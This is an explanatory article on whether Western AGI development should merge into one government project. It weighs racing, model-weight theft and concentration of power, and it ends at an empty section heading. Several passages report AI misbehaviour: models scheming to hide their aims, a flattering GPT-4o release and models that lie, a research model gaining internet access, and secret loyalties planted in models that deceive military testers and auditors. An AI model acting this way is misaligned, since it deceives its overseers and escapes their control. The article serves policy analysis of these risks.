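# Should there be just one Western AGI project?

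## Calls for a single project before December 2024

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Several American companies are competing with each other and with Chinese developers to build it. Since 2024, people who work on AI policy have argued over whether these Western efforts should stay separate or merge into one project backed by the US government. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that produced the atomic bomb. People who favor a merger mostly expect it to keep the technology out of foreign hands and to leave more time for safety work. Their opponents fear it would give a small group more power than anyone else could check.

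### How developers train a model, and who can afford to

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, until the network has picked up the patterns in its data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that nobody writes the network's rules by hand. The finished weights are the model, so anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the training, which is why theft comes up so often in this debate.

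Training begins with pre-training, the largest stage, in which the network learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Later stages, called post-training, adapt the model to particular uses. Pre-training takes a lot of computing power because the developer has to adjust a vast number of weights again and again across all of that data. Doing this in a reasonable time requires many thousands of specialized chips working in parallel. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in November 2026 that the computing power used to train the most capable language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold a year. The largest AI data centers now have a power capacity of almost a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes.

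The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a developer starting from scratch needs hundreds of millions of dollars to produce a leading system. Total spending is far higher, since companies also pay for experiments and for running their models for customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These costs limit how many companies can compete, and they are one argument for merging, since a single project could pool everyone's chips.

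The US frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out that China has dozens of companies making competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. New developers keep emerging from unexpected industries, such as the food-delivery company Meituan, which released a strong model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Commentators mostly argue over whether China is weeks or months behind. Gul considers the spread of companies partly a strength, because China would still be competitive after one or two failures. A Western merger would instead reduce the number of leading developers from about three to one.

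### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a single project in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays he posted in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, and later founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios called the series speculative but a useful synthesis of conversations at the top of Silicon Valley (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). In his summary of the series, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

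The fourth chapter, *The Project*, is about what the US government would do once it believed this. Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He compared the change he expected to the spring of 2020, when American officials went within weeks from playing down Covid to shutting down the country and spending more than a tenth of national output on the response. He expected a similarly sudden consensus in Washington on AI after a few more leaps in capability, some frightening demonstrations (such as a model that helps a novice make a bioweapon, or one that breaks into critical systems by itself), and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies. The companies would then merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would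 move to a secure site, and superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would follow by 2030.

He gave five reasons why the government had to be in charge.

- **Military power.** He expected superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so that its development would be a defense project whether or not private companies nominally ran it.
- **Chain of command.** A chief executive with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the state for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies, he wrote, "collapsed the first time they were tested".
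- **Security.** No private company could keep its weights from a determined Chinese espionage effort. Doing so would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centers, with help from the intelligence agencies.
- **Safety.** Commercial rivals would race through the most dangerous period. A single authority could decide to give up some of its lead, the time by which it is ahead of its rivals, to fix a problem.
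- **International order.** Someone would have to win the race against authoritarian states and then stop superintelligence from spreading to others. He wanted Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO democracies inside the effort, and an offer of peaceful benefits for countries that stayed out of the race.

Aschenbrenner's proposal amounts in substance to one project, since it merges efforts under one core team, but the project need not be publicly owned. He thought a joint venture of cloud companies, AI companies and the government more likely, perhaps through defense contracts, and compared it to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. That comparison is awkward for him, because Boeing and Lockheed Martin compete for the same contracts. Much of what he wanted from the state, such as vetting, guarded data centers and a lawful chain of command, could in principle cover several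 contractors. Pooling chips and having the power to slow everyone down together come closer to requiring a merger, though even there he rather quickly dismissed the alternative, regulation, arguing that the period would be more like fighting a war than writing safety standards.

He also insisted that his main claim was descriptive: the government would step in whether or not people wanted it to. But the chapter, which has a section on why the Project is "the only way", plainly argues for the Project as well as predicting it. He had doubts about the government's competence. He recalled that at the start of the atomic program, officials made the physicist Enrico Fermi wait months for only $6,000. He admitted that he was not sure a government project could handle the hardest safety decisions, but he thought startups would do worse. On oversight, he offered little beyond a role for Congress and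 Senate confirmation for key officials, and he complained that hardly anyone had worked on the problem.

### The Commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

Five months later, the idea reached Congress through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The USCC's 12 members voted unanimously for its *2024 Report to Congress* (November 19, 2024). The report makes 32 recommendations, ten of them listed as key. The first key recommendation is that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

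The commissioners defined AGI more strictly than usual, but inconsistently. They described it as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and then added that such systems would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that only equaled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so it is hard to tell when the program would have reached its goal.

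The Commission's request is milder than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. It asked Congress to give the executive branch authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center "companies and others". It also asked for a "DX Rating" for the AI supply chain, the top grade in the system the Defense Department uses to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Neither measure requires any company to merge or close. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, confirmed this reading in an interview with Axios (2025). He said the program would have to work through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. In his view, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program were also contracts with industry.

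The Commission called for state funding and a national goal, while Aschenbrenner called for a merger. People often mention the two proposals together because both are modeled on the atomic bomb project, but a government could do everything the Commission listed and still have three better-funded companies racing each other.

There was also less evidence for the recommendation than its place at the top of the list suggests. The evidence comes from the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Its key findings on AI are that the United States leads in models and total computing power, and that the United States and like-minded countries lead in advanced chips. None of these findings concerns AGI or a Chinese program to develop it. When the Axios interviewer asked about the danger of losing control of such systems, Kuiken replied that there were risks along the way, but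 that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, placed the options on a spectrum of state control, with a single project under direct government command at the extreme end. She also described a way to create such a project without buying any company. The government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this without action by Congress or the courts.

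### The Forethought note

On December 3, 2024, two weeks after the Commission's report, the research group Forethought published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which examines whether merging Western projects would be a good idea. Tom Davidson did the original thinking, and Rose Hadshar helped with the later thinking, the structure and the writing. They started from the view that some plans for governing AI already assumed a merger, and that nobody had analyzed the question in enough detail given its importance. They called the paper a "rough research note", shared it for feedback, and said they were less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Forethought updated it on March 21, 2025.

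Davidson and Hadshar defined centralization as either merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Either would need heavy US government involvement, which might amount to nationalization, though they thought lighter forms more likely.

"Should there be just one Western AGI project?" uses "Western" to mean mostly American, for two reasons. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but is effectively a US company here, because most of its data centers are in the United States. And on the paper's forecast, AGI will arrive too soon for any developer outside the US and China to have a plausible chance of building it. The paper does not treat this narrowing as very important to its argument. If serious projects arose in other Western countries, merging them would bring a larger benefit, because regulators struggle to restrain a race across borders, and a larger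 harm, because it would concentrate power that had been more widely spread. A merger would also be less likely to happen.

In a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, one reader objected that if a regulator decides who may train which models, and when, then development is already effectively centralized. Davidson disagreed. He and Hadshar had used the word to mean "there's just one project doing pre-training", so rules that enforce safety practices, or an official body that must approve each new training run, do not count as centralization. He said their main worry was one project having sole control of an extremely powerful technology, which is different from having several regulated companies. The definition matters to the argument because it makes tight regulation an alternative to a merger. It also means that development is centralized if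 one project pre-trains the models, even if many companies adapt and sell them.

Pre-training may be a weaker dividing line now than it was in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used. The more of a model's ability comes from these later steps, the less a monopoly on pre-training alone would control.

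The note's reasoning starts from a very abstract picture of several blobs being squashed into one. There are then fewer blobs, so they interact differently, and there is less surface to protect. For AGI projects, the interactions that matter are racing (how much each project is under pressure to hurry) and the balance of power between projects, governments and everyone else. The surface is the attack surface, meaning all the systems, people and buildings through which an intruder could get in.

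Davidson and Hadshar then traced the effects of these changes on four outcomes: AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over people; whether the US or China reaches AGI first; proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors, by theft or otherwise; and the concentration of power in a small group.

| Outcome | Expected effect of a single project | What the effect depends on |
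|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Risk could rise or fall | Whether merging worsens the race with China, and how harmful racing between Western companies would otherwise be |
| US reaches AGI before China | Could become more or less likely | Whether merging slows the US or speeds up China, and how much it improves security |
| Proliferation | Risk falls, by a little or a lot | The size of the attack surface, how serious the attacks become, and how secure several projects could be |
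| Power concentration | Risk rises, by a little or a lot | How well the project's designers limit its power |

Stronger security makes it harder for China to steal model weights, which lengthens the real American lead. With a longer lead, the US has less reason to rush and more time for safety. A merger that frightened China into a larger effort of its own could undo these gains.

The effect on two of the outcomes could therefore go either way, while for the other two its direction is known but its size is not. The note has no model for combining the four, and it acknowledges that it does not work out how to weigh a somewhat lower chance of one disaster against a higher chance of another. It also considers the claim, close to Aschenbrenner's, that a merger is coming whatever anyone prefers, but finds it unconvincing. It concludes that it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good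 or bad, with a tentative best guess of "probably net bad" because of the power it would concentrate.

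## Racing, safety and model theft

Davidson and Hadshar's guess that a merger would be net bad depends on its benefits being small as well as its dangers being large. They doubted that one project would do much to reduce racing or to stop China from stealing the weights. Readers on LessWrong and the related EA Forum disputed many of the steps in this reasoning, and Davidson and Hadshar conceded some points.

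### Racing between Western companies

A company that expects a rival to release a better model next month has a reason to cut its safety tests short. If every company reasons this way, all of them test less than they would like to. A single project would have no Western rivals, so most of this pressure should disappear.

Davidson and Hadshar expected a smaller gain. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and the government could slow down several companies by regulating them. When a reader asked which rules they meant, Hadshar suggested thresholds on computing power, mandatory testing, transparency and security requirements, and perhaps licenses above some level of risk. Competition can also reward safety, because it gives companies a motive to look for flaws in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products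 if customers want them and can tell the difference.

Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher who wrote the most detailed reply, had seen no such race to the top in the year before the note came out. Companies had published safety research, but most of it had no direct use in products, and he doubted that they would share valuable methods with competitors. He added that hardly any customers seemed to care when OpenAI's safety team disappeared. Davidson answered that customers had no selfish reason to care yet, but would if an AI might act against them. Scher replied that an advanced model with bad goals would probably behave well in everyday use, so customers would have nothing to complain about.

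Two decisions from 2026 give some evidence of how companies behave under competition. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which critics later held against it, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). One would expect this if stopping alone mainly helps rivals. But *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. So competition does not rule out a pause, though this one lasted eleven days and followed an incident at OpenAI itself. Pausing for many months on ambiguous evidence would be much harder.

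A merger probably has its clearest safety advantage here. One reader pointed out that fewer people need convincing to stop one project than to stop several, and Hadshar agreed. Another imagined researchers seeing early signs of scheming, where a model hides its real aims from its developers. A single project could study the problem before going further. A regulator could order several companies to do the same, but most of the people able to understand the problem would probably work for those companies. Davidson and Hadshar thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the worst effects of racing, but listed this among the judgments they might have wrong. If they are wrong, the case for merging is considerably stronger.

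### Racing with China

A regulator in Washington has no authority over Chinese developers, so the main influence on the race with China is the size of the American lead. With a two-year lead, the US could spend a year testing and fixing its systems and still finish first, which it could not do with a two-month lead. Davidson and Hadshar thought the extra time would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival. If merging pooled American chips and sped up development now, the US could go more slowly at that stage and still stay ahead. Speeding up could therefore reduce racing, especially if the winner takes everything. The effect depends on governments acting rationally and judging the lead correctly, though Davidson and Hadshar suspected that mistakes would increase racing about as often as they reduced it.

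They saw several ways in which a merger could fail to produce the longer lead, or could waste it:

- China might merge its own developers in response, and might do it faster and more efficiently than the US.
- A merged American project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could mean fewer new ideas.
- China might try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips.
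- A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with time to spare.

The US-China Commission's proposal makes the political risk look serious. If a program's stated purpose is to race to AGI, an official who proposed a six-month halt would be arguing against that purpose.

John Wentworth, a LessWrong writer, made the strongest challenge to the assumption that merging speeds up progress. He thought a merger would slow progress massively, and that the Forethought note had missed the most important consideration. In the note's comments on the EA Forum, Xavier O'Rourke argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which research to pursue, how to find faults in a training run and what to write down. A badly run organization with ten times the budget might therefore achieve less than a well-run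 one, and he thought a single project would probably be managed less well than the best of several competitors. Hadshar tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow development than to speed it up, but said she could change her mind if it brought much more computing power. Another reader thought a monopoly could move faster because it could charge high prices and pay its researchers less.

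Someone then asked whether government control had slowed the American nuclear program, and was told that the Manhattan Project had clearly sped up the bomb, because hardly any Western money or groups had been working on one before. That is slightly too strong, since Britain had already started. Fusion power seemed a better comparison for merging AGI projects. In the 1960s there were many fusion projects and people learned quickly. Then one faction persuaded governments to fund ever larger tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold hot plasma with magnets. On this account, that faction won most of the funding for about half a century, and better designs may have gone undiscovered.

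A skeptic thought this had cause and effect backwards. In their view, fusion was hard because the magnets, electronics and manufacturing were not good enough, and a field that needs huge machines tends to centralize. A third participant replied that today's fusion companies are testing many advances, some decades old, and that about half use designs other than the tokamak. For example, researchers could have tried ceramic superconductors in tokamaks in the 1990s but did not.

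Neither precedent settles much. The Manhattan Project began from almost nothing, whereas a Western AGI project would absorb several companies that are already spending billions. Fusion is a closer match in one respect, because a merged AGI project would have to choose among research directions that companies can now try in parallel. But unlike fusion, AI has many paying customers who can fund the alternatives.

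If Wentworth is right about the slowdown, it is unclear whether that supports or weakens the case for merging. The note counted slower progress against merging because it would shrink the lead over China. One of its authors conceded in reply that a slowdown could equally count in favor, since it would leave more time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The same author disliked buying time through general incompetence and preferred a project that could put risk reduction first. A slowdown also gives America extra time only if China does not use it to catch up.

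Two papers question the national race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (January 2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the usual reason for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals who understand this have reason to use force to prevent it. They also argued that a hurried developer is more likely to lose control of what it builds, and they saw cooperation between states as safer and achievable. Peter Barnett and Scher reached a similar position in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025). They considered a US national project as one of several possible futures, warned that it risked war and loss of control, and preferred that countries jointly build the means to halt dangerous development.

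These are arguments against racing, and a merger need not be part of a race. But Hadshar thought a merger to beat China was much more likely than one to make AI safe, given how much political talk there already was about beating China. When someone else asked why there should not be one global project, another participant answered that the case for joining the American and Chinese efforts is probably stronger than the case for a Western merger, because the US government can regulate American companies but nobody can regulate both countries. Hadshar thought the two governments were very unlikely to agree to a joint project.

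### How many attempts

Scher's main objection was that the note left out a danger that exists even without racing. He pictured an urn full of possible AIs, some aligned and some misaligned. Each project that builds AGI draws from the urn, so more projects mean more chances of drawing a misaligned system. Racing adds to the danger by making developers careless, which raises the share of misaligned AIs in the urn.

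He used 5% to illustrate the risk in one draw. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* draws is bad is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three draws and 26% for six.

The real increase is probably smaller, because the draws are not fully independent. The companies hire from the same pool of researchers and train their models in similar ways. If their projects would all succeed or all fail together, six would carry the same 5% risk as one. The number of draws also depends on how many generations of models each project trains, so a single project that trains six generations draws six times. The comparison also assumes that merging leaves the 5% risk unchanged. A single project with a 14% risk, perhaps because it was rushing to beat China, would be as dangerous as three independent projects with a 5% risk each.

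The argument also requires that one misaligned AI be enough to cause a catastrophe. Scher believed it was, because he expected that if equally well-equipped actors tried to destroy and to protect humanity, the destroyers would win. He gave engineered pandemics and extortion as examples of attacks that are hard to stop. An aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one would therefore not help much. He wanted a tightly controlled process in which people inspect each new system and use the aligned ones for safety research before they risk building another. Merging projects would reduce the number of developers taking that risk, but would not by itself make the remaining ones that patient.

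Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment, and she was not convinced that going from one project to two or three would do harm overall. She worried more about a misaligned AI with no rivals than about one that had to contend with powerful aligned systems. Davidson went further and suggested that "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible company could find a reliable alignment method and share it. It could also show by experiment that ordinary training produces AIs that seek power, which would make everyone take the problem more seriously, or find a safe and profitable way to develop AI, which would leave its competitors no excuse for developing it unsafely.

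He said he would prefer five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. Suppose instead that any project, whether alone or one of five, has an independent 40% chance. The probability that at least one of five succeeds is 92%, so five projects look far better than one if a single success is enough to protect everybody. But the probability that all five succeed is only 1%, so they look far worse if a single failure is enough to ruin everybody.

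Scher estimated how likely each of Davidson's three examples was to change the risk of catastrophe meaningfully if it happened: 75% for a shared alignment solution, 30% for experimental evidence and 20% for better practices. He doubted that companies would share a solution, and he asked what would follow from the evidence. If the government responded by stopping everyone else, that already seemed to him like centralization. But he became more optimistic about the value of experiments, which Davidson thought would be less likely if four of the top five companies had to close.

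The remaining disagreement was partly about timing. Davidson believed that, for the next few years, one good project would help more than one bad project would hurt. He accepted that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. That is a reason to keep several projects now without ruling out a merger later, though the companies and the government would have to recognize in time that the balance had changed.

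The two sides moved closer in a later exchange, after OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Scher wrote that companies had released models that "blatantly lie", and that customers, himself included, used them anyway because they were so capable. His correspondent, apparently Davidson, agreed that this counted against relying on consumer pressure, but doubted that a typical government-led project would do much better. Other conversations had also made the correspondent more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but now also thought two were probably better than six. On that view, the best number of projects may be more than one but fewer than there are now.

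### Stealing the weights

A merger changes how hard the weights are to steal and how much anyone wants to steal them. With fewer projects, there are fewer security systems that can fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. A single project would also have a bigger security budget and closer access to government experts. But a larger workforce gives spies more people to recruit. Hadshar gave the example of the government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000. She was answering a reader who had pointed out that, with total resources held constant, the attack surface should shrink because engineers would have one set of software to check rather than three.

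Scher thought that differences between companies made several projects much less secure than one, because a thief can pick the weakest. In his made-up example, an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, the attacker has to split its effort, and its chance of success at each falls to 33%. Its chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. To match the single project's 50%, each of the three would have to cut its risk to about 21%.

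This calculation assumes that the three break-ins are independent and that any theft does equal harm. Companies that use the same software may share a flaw, in which case one successful method would work on all of them and the combined risk would be below 70%. The model a thief takes from the weakest company may also be worse than the leader's. Scher knew that equal capability was a poor assumption, but he defended it because separate projects only balance each other's power if they are roughly equal. The example also fixes the single project's risk at 50%. If the merger provoked an attack strong enough to raise that to 70%, the single project would lose its advantage.

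The most technical exchange was about whether merging the projects would make model theft more likely. A reader objected that the note compared projects at the same date, when the merged project would have more resources and therefore more capable models, which people would naturally try harder to steal. The reader argued that projects should be compared at the same level of capability. The thief would then have the same incentive in both cases, and the single project would have better security, so merging would make theft less likely. If merging also brought AGI sooner, that would be a separate effect.

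Hadshar accepted that her thinking was probably somewhat confused. Davidson answered that the decision to merge is a signal. If the US government pooled all its resources to build AGI as soon as possible, China would try harder to steal the weights, and to build AGI itself, than if private companies had reached the same capabilities. The reader found this plausible but thought "incentive" was the wrong word, and it was changed to "motivation". The correction about equal capability still matters, because it leaves the signal as the main reason to expect more theft. If the signal is weak, a merger probably makes theft less likely.

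The effect may also depend on who is stealing. Better security should stop criminals and weaker states, which lack the skill to get past it. China is among the most capable attackers and has the strongest reason to keep trying, especially if a merger made it less likely to reach AGI first on its own. Forethought therefore expected a merger to do more to prevent proliferation in general than to prevent Chinese theft.

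*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* explains how protecting models from theft could encourage countries to race. If the loser can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a short advantage and losing is not so bad. Secure weights make winning more valuable and losing more frightening, so both countries have more reason to hurry. Davidson and Hadshar recognized this possibility, but guessed that better security would reduce racing on balance because the US would feel safer in its lead. They called it a complicated empirical question.

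Security is usually rated on a scale from SL1 to SL5, which comes from a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by the world's leading cyber powers. SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable of those powers. When a reader objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, Hadshar replied that they need to be secure enough, not as secure as a single project would be. She expected that the government could provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects.

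When outsiders assessed the companies, their security was far from adequate. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most of them at security level 2 or 3, and estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and huge investment. It favored a partnership between government and industry. *Implications of the AI security gap*, written a year after the RAND report, also judged the companies to be far from secure against states, and warned that closing the gap would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. The companies may have improved since. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, but it introduced that measure after a model had got out, which is a different problem from a foreign intelligence service stealing one.

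If level 5 takes years to build, a merger would not provide it quickly either. The government would have one project to protect instead of three, but it would still need the same new technology. If the merger alarmed China, the government might also have less time before the serious attacks began.

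## Concentration of power and designs to limit it

Davidson and Hadshar's main reason for opposing a merger was the power that the one remaining project would hold.

### How merging concentrates power

The most direct effect that Forethought describes is the loss of Western competitors. The project would combine the chips, staff and money now split among several companies, and it would have no Western rivals to scrutinize it. Today a rival company has the expertise to recognize malpractice at OpenAI or Google and a commercial reason to expose it. After a merger, most people able to judge the project's work would be its employees. The project would also have less reason to guarantee that its models serve society rather than their developers, because dissatisfied customers could not switch to a competitor.

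People outside the project would also have worse access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, while a monopoly could keep its best systems to itself. Davidson and Hadshar expected future systems to let people improve their lives on an unprecedented scale, so a population without those systems would be far weaker than the project that had them.

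A single project would also have closer ties with the US government. Any AGI developer will probably work closely with Washington, but the president and other officials can follow only so many companies in detail, so each project gets more of their attention when there are fewer. A single project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less able to check each other.

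A merger could in theory spread power more evenly. If several American companies would otherwise get so far ahead that the US could dominate the world, a merger that slowed them down would leave China with some power too. Forethought gives this possibility little weight because it depends on so many conditions.

### From concentrated power to a coup

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and they can refuse. Several South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Soldiers and officials could no longer refuse if AI had replaced them.

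Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three risk factors for a coup: AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

A secret loyalty is a hidden bias in an AI system toward the interests of its developers or a small group. The system might give subtly slanted advice, or it might behave well until it receives a certain signal. Installing one in a major model today would take a lot of technical work, and somebody would probably notice. It becomes easier to do and to hide once AI does most AI research, because a chief executive could then replace researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could build the same loyalty into its successors, eventually including systems that control weapons. By the time the army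 tested the systems it was buying, they might be good enough at deception to pass.

A merger would make such a loyalty harder to find. Several companies of similar ability can inspect each other's models, and their systems can monitor each other in sensitive jobs. If a single project were far ahead, nobody outside would understand its techniques well enough to audit it. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems doing the audit might share the same loyalty. The government and the military would also depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect everything they used. However, fierce competition can also make tampering harder to find, because it gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would catch it.

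Exclusive access to advanced AI can lead to a coup even if the army never adopts AI weapons. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI speeds up AI research, models could improve enormously in a few months, and a monopoly would have no commercial reason to keep the delay short. Access could also narrow inside the project. Researchers who lose their jobs to AI also lose their access to it, while a chief executive or a president could demand unmonitored use, citing productivity or national security. That person could have the systems design weapons, hack military robots, plan election campaigns or find gaps in constitutional law. They would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

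All of this assumes AI well beyond the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyberattacks. Davidson and his coauthors thought that executives or officials could abuse their positions even if several companies developed such AI, though they considered the risk significantly higher with one project.

Proposed safeguards include training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone give an AI a secret loyalty. Under these proposals, outside auditors would be able to examine a model's internals and training data, and security measures would restrict senior executives as well as outsiders. Developers would give employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties access to AI's strategic and research abilities. More dangerous abilities, such as weapons design, would be withheld from the public and overseen by several government bodies. Armies would buy AI from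 several independent projects, which would be impossible if all the projects merged.

"Should there be just one Western AGI project?" advised governments to avoid centralizing unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. If a government did centralize, the paper favored a public-private partnership over nationalization, with several organizations selling the models and legislators, courts and ideally allied countries overseeing the work. It acknowledged that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections. But it argued that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts.

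### The verdict and what could overturn it

Davidson and Hadshar weigh the large harm of concentrated power against the small gains they expect from a merger. They argue that concentrated power makes a permanent dictatorship more likely. Even without a coup, it leaves fewer people able to influence the future or explore different ideas of what a good one would be. They think a merger would do little to prevent AI takeover or help the US reach AGI before China, and would stop little theft that the government could not also stop with several companies.

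They listed several ways in which this could be wrong:

- **Security.** It might be possible to protect one project well enough, but not several.
- **Regulation.** Rules for competing companies might fail, especially in a field this young.
- **China.** China might lack the chips to speed up much, or the US might merge its companies with surprising efficiency. The American lead would then grow.
- **Design.** Somebody might find a reliable way for a single project to sell advanced AI widely and keep the risk of a coup low.
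- **Other dangers.** AI takeover, or the spread of weapons that could end the world, might outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Davidson and Hadshar doubted this but had not modeled it. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many others' estimates.
- **Realistic options.** A very good single project might become possible, or the realistic versions of several projects might be bad.

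They also allowed that a merger might turn out to be more inevitable than they thought.

One reader argued that the whole case against a merger depends on its low estimate of the risk of AI takeover, because who holds power matters only if people stay in control of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger cuts the takeover risk by a quarter but adds four percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 8%, the merger cuts it by two points, less than the four it adds to the risk of dictatorship, so it does more harm than good. If the takeover risk starts at 40%, the merger cuts it by ten points and is clearly worth it.

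Davidson and Hadshar reply that a merger may not reduce the risk of takeover at all, because it would probably make the race with China worse. If that raised the risk by a quarter, an estimate of 40% would rise to 50%, while an estimate of 8% would rise only to 10%. A high estimate therefore makes the decision more important but doesn't determine whether to merge. Someone very worried about takeover still has to show that a merger would reduce the risk, and Scher's point about the number of attempts is one reason to think it might.

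Davidson and Hadshar preferred improving both arrangements to campaigning for either, because they thought the difference between good and bad versions of each mattered much more than the number of projects. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly run by a few people close to the president, or an accountable body with strict limits. Several companies could face rules that waste their safety staff's time and prevent nothing, or rules that reliably stop dangerous work. It therefore makes sense to work on things that help either way, such as methods for detecting secret loyalties.

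This is sensible advice, but both arrangements depend on the same government to work well. An administration that cannot regulate three companies well will probably not run one project well. One reader had stopped weighing the benefits of a merger because they expected President Trump to appoint someone who would ignore the dangers.

### Designs that rely on American law

Davidson and Hadshar knew of no plan that came close to solving the problem of concentrated power. They asked what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful enough. Companies in a competitive market have to sell their products to survive, whereas a monopoly would share its technology only because a policy required it, and policies are easier to reverse than market pressure.

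One suggestion from Forethought is to keep the project's role as small as possible. The project would pre-train models, test them for catastrophic risks and do the further training this work required. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies. In a longer version posted in the LessWrong discussion, more than five companies would adapt these models, build products and compete for customers. The law would ban the project from every other activity, so it could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on political lobbying. Since only one organization could increase the computing power used in pre-training, Western companies would no longer race each other at that stage.

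The proposal would greatly improve public access, and several groups of outside experts would still work with the models. But the longer version also lets the project turn its models into AI researchers, which somebody would need in order to insert secret loyalties or pull far ahead of everyone else. All the companies would also build on the same underlying model, so a loyalty hidden in it could reach every product. The proposal relies on a legal ban and close monitoring, and includes the caveat that more work is needed to see whether these would hold.

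Hastings-Woodhouse looked inside the project instead. She took no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, and proposed seven safety features in case it did:

1. channels for reporting dangerous capabilities and for dissent
2. rules for pausing work
3. a board with binding authority
4. internal auditors and a separate team to estimate risk
5. a division to track rivals and plan for crises
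6. research on verifying international agreements
7. limits on how far AI may speed up AI research

Under the pause rules, anyone on a technical team, however junior, could halt a training run if they suspected an imminent danger, though increasingly senior people would have to approve a longer stop. Technical teams would have to convince the board that each major step was safe, such as pre-training or using a new model internally, and the board could let them continue only by a supermajority. The board would be made up of civilian experts, and Congress would give it this authority by law. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested modeling their appointment on bodies such as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where the president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats.

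These rules protect much better against an unsafe model than against an ambitious president. The board would judge technical safety and, as far as possible, stay out of decisions about how to use AI strategically. Hastings-Woodhouse excluded concentration of power from the scope of her report, though she did want the project to prepare for an internal coup, perhaps with an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Military intervention would be a poor safeguard if the army's AI came from the project, and neither measure would help much if the commander in chief were the one abusing it.

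### Designs that rely on investors and other countries

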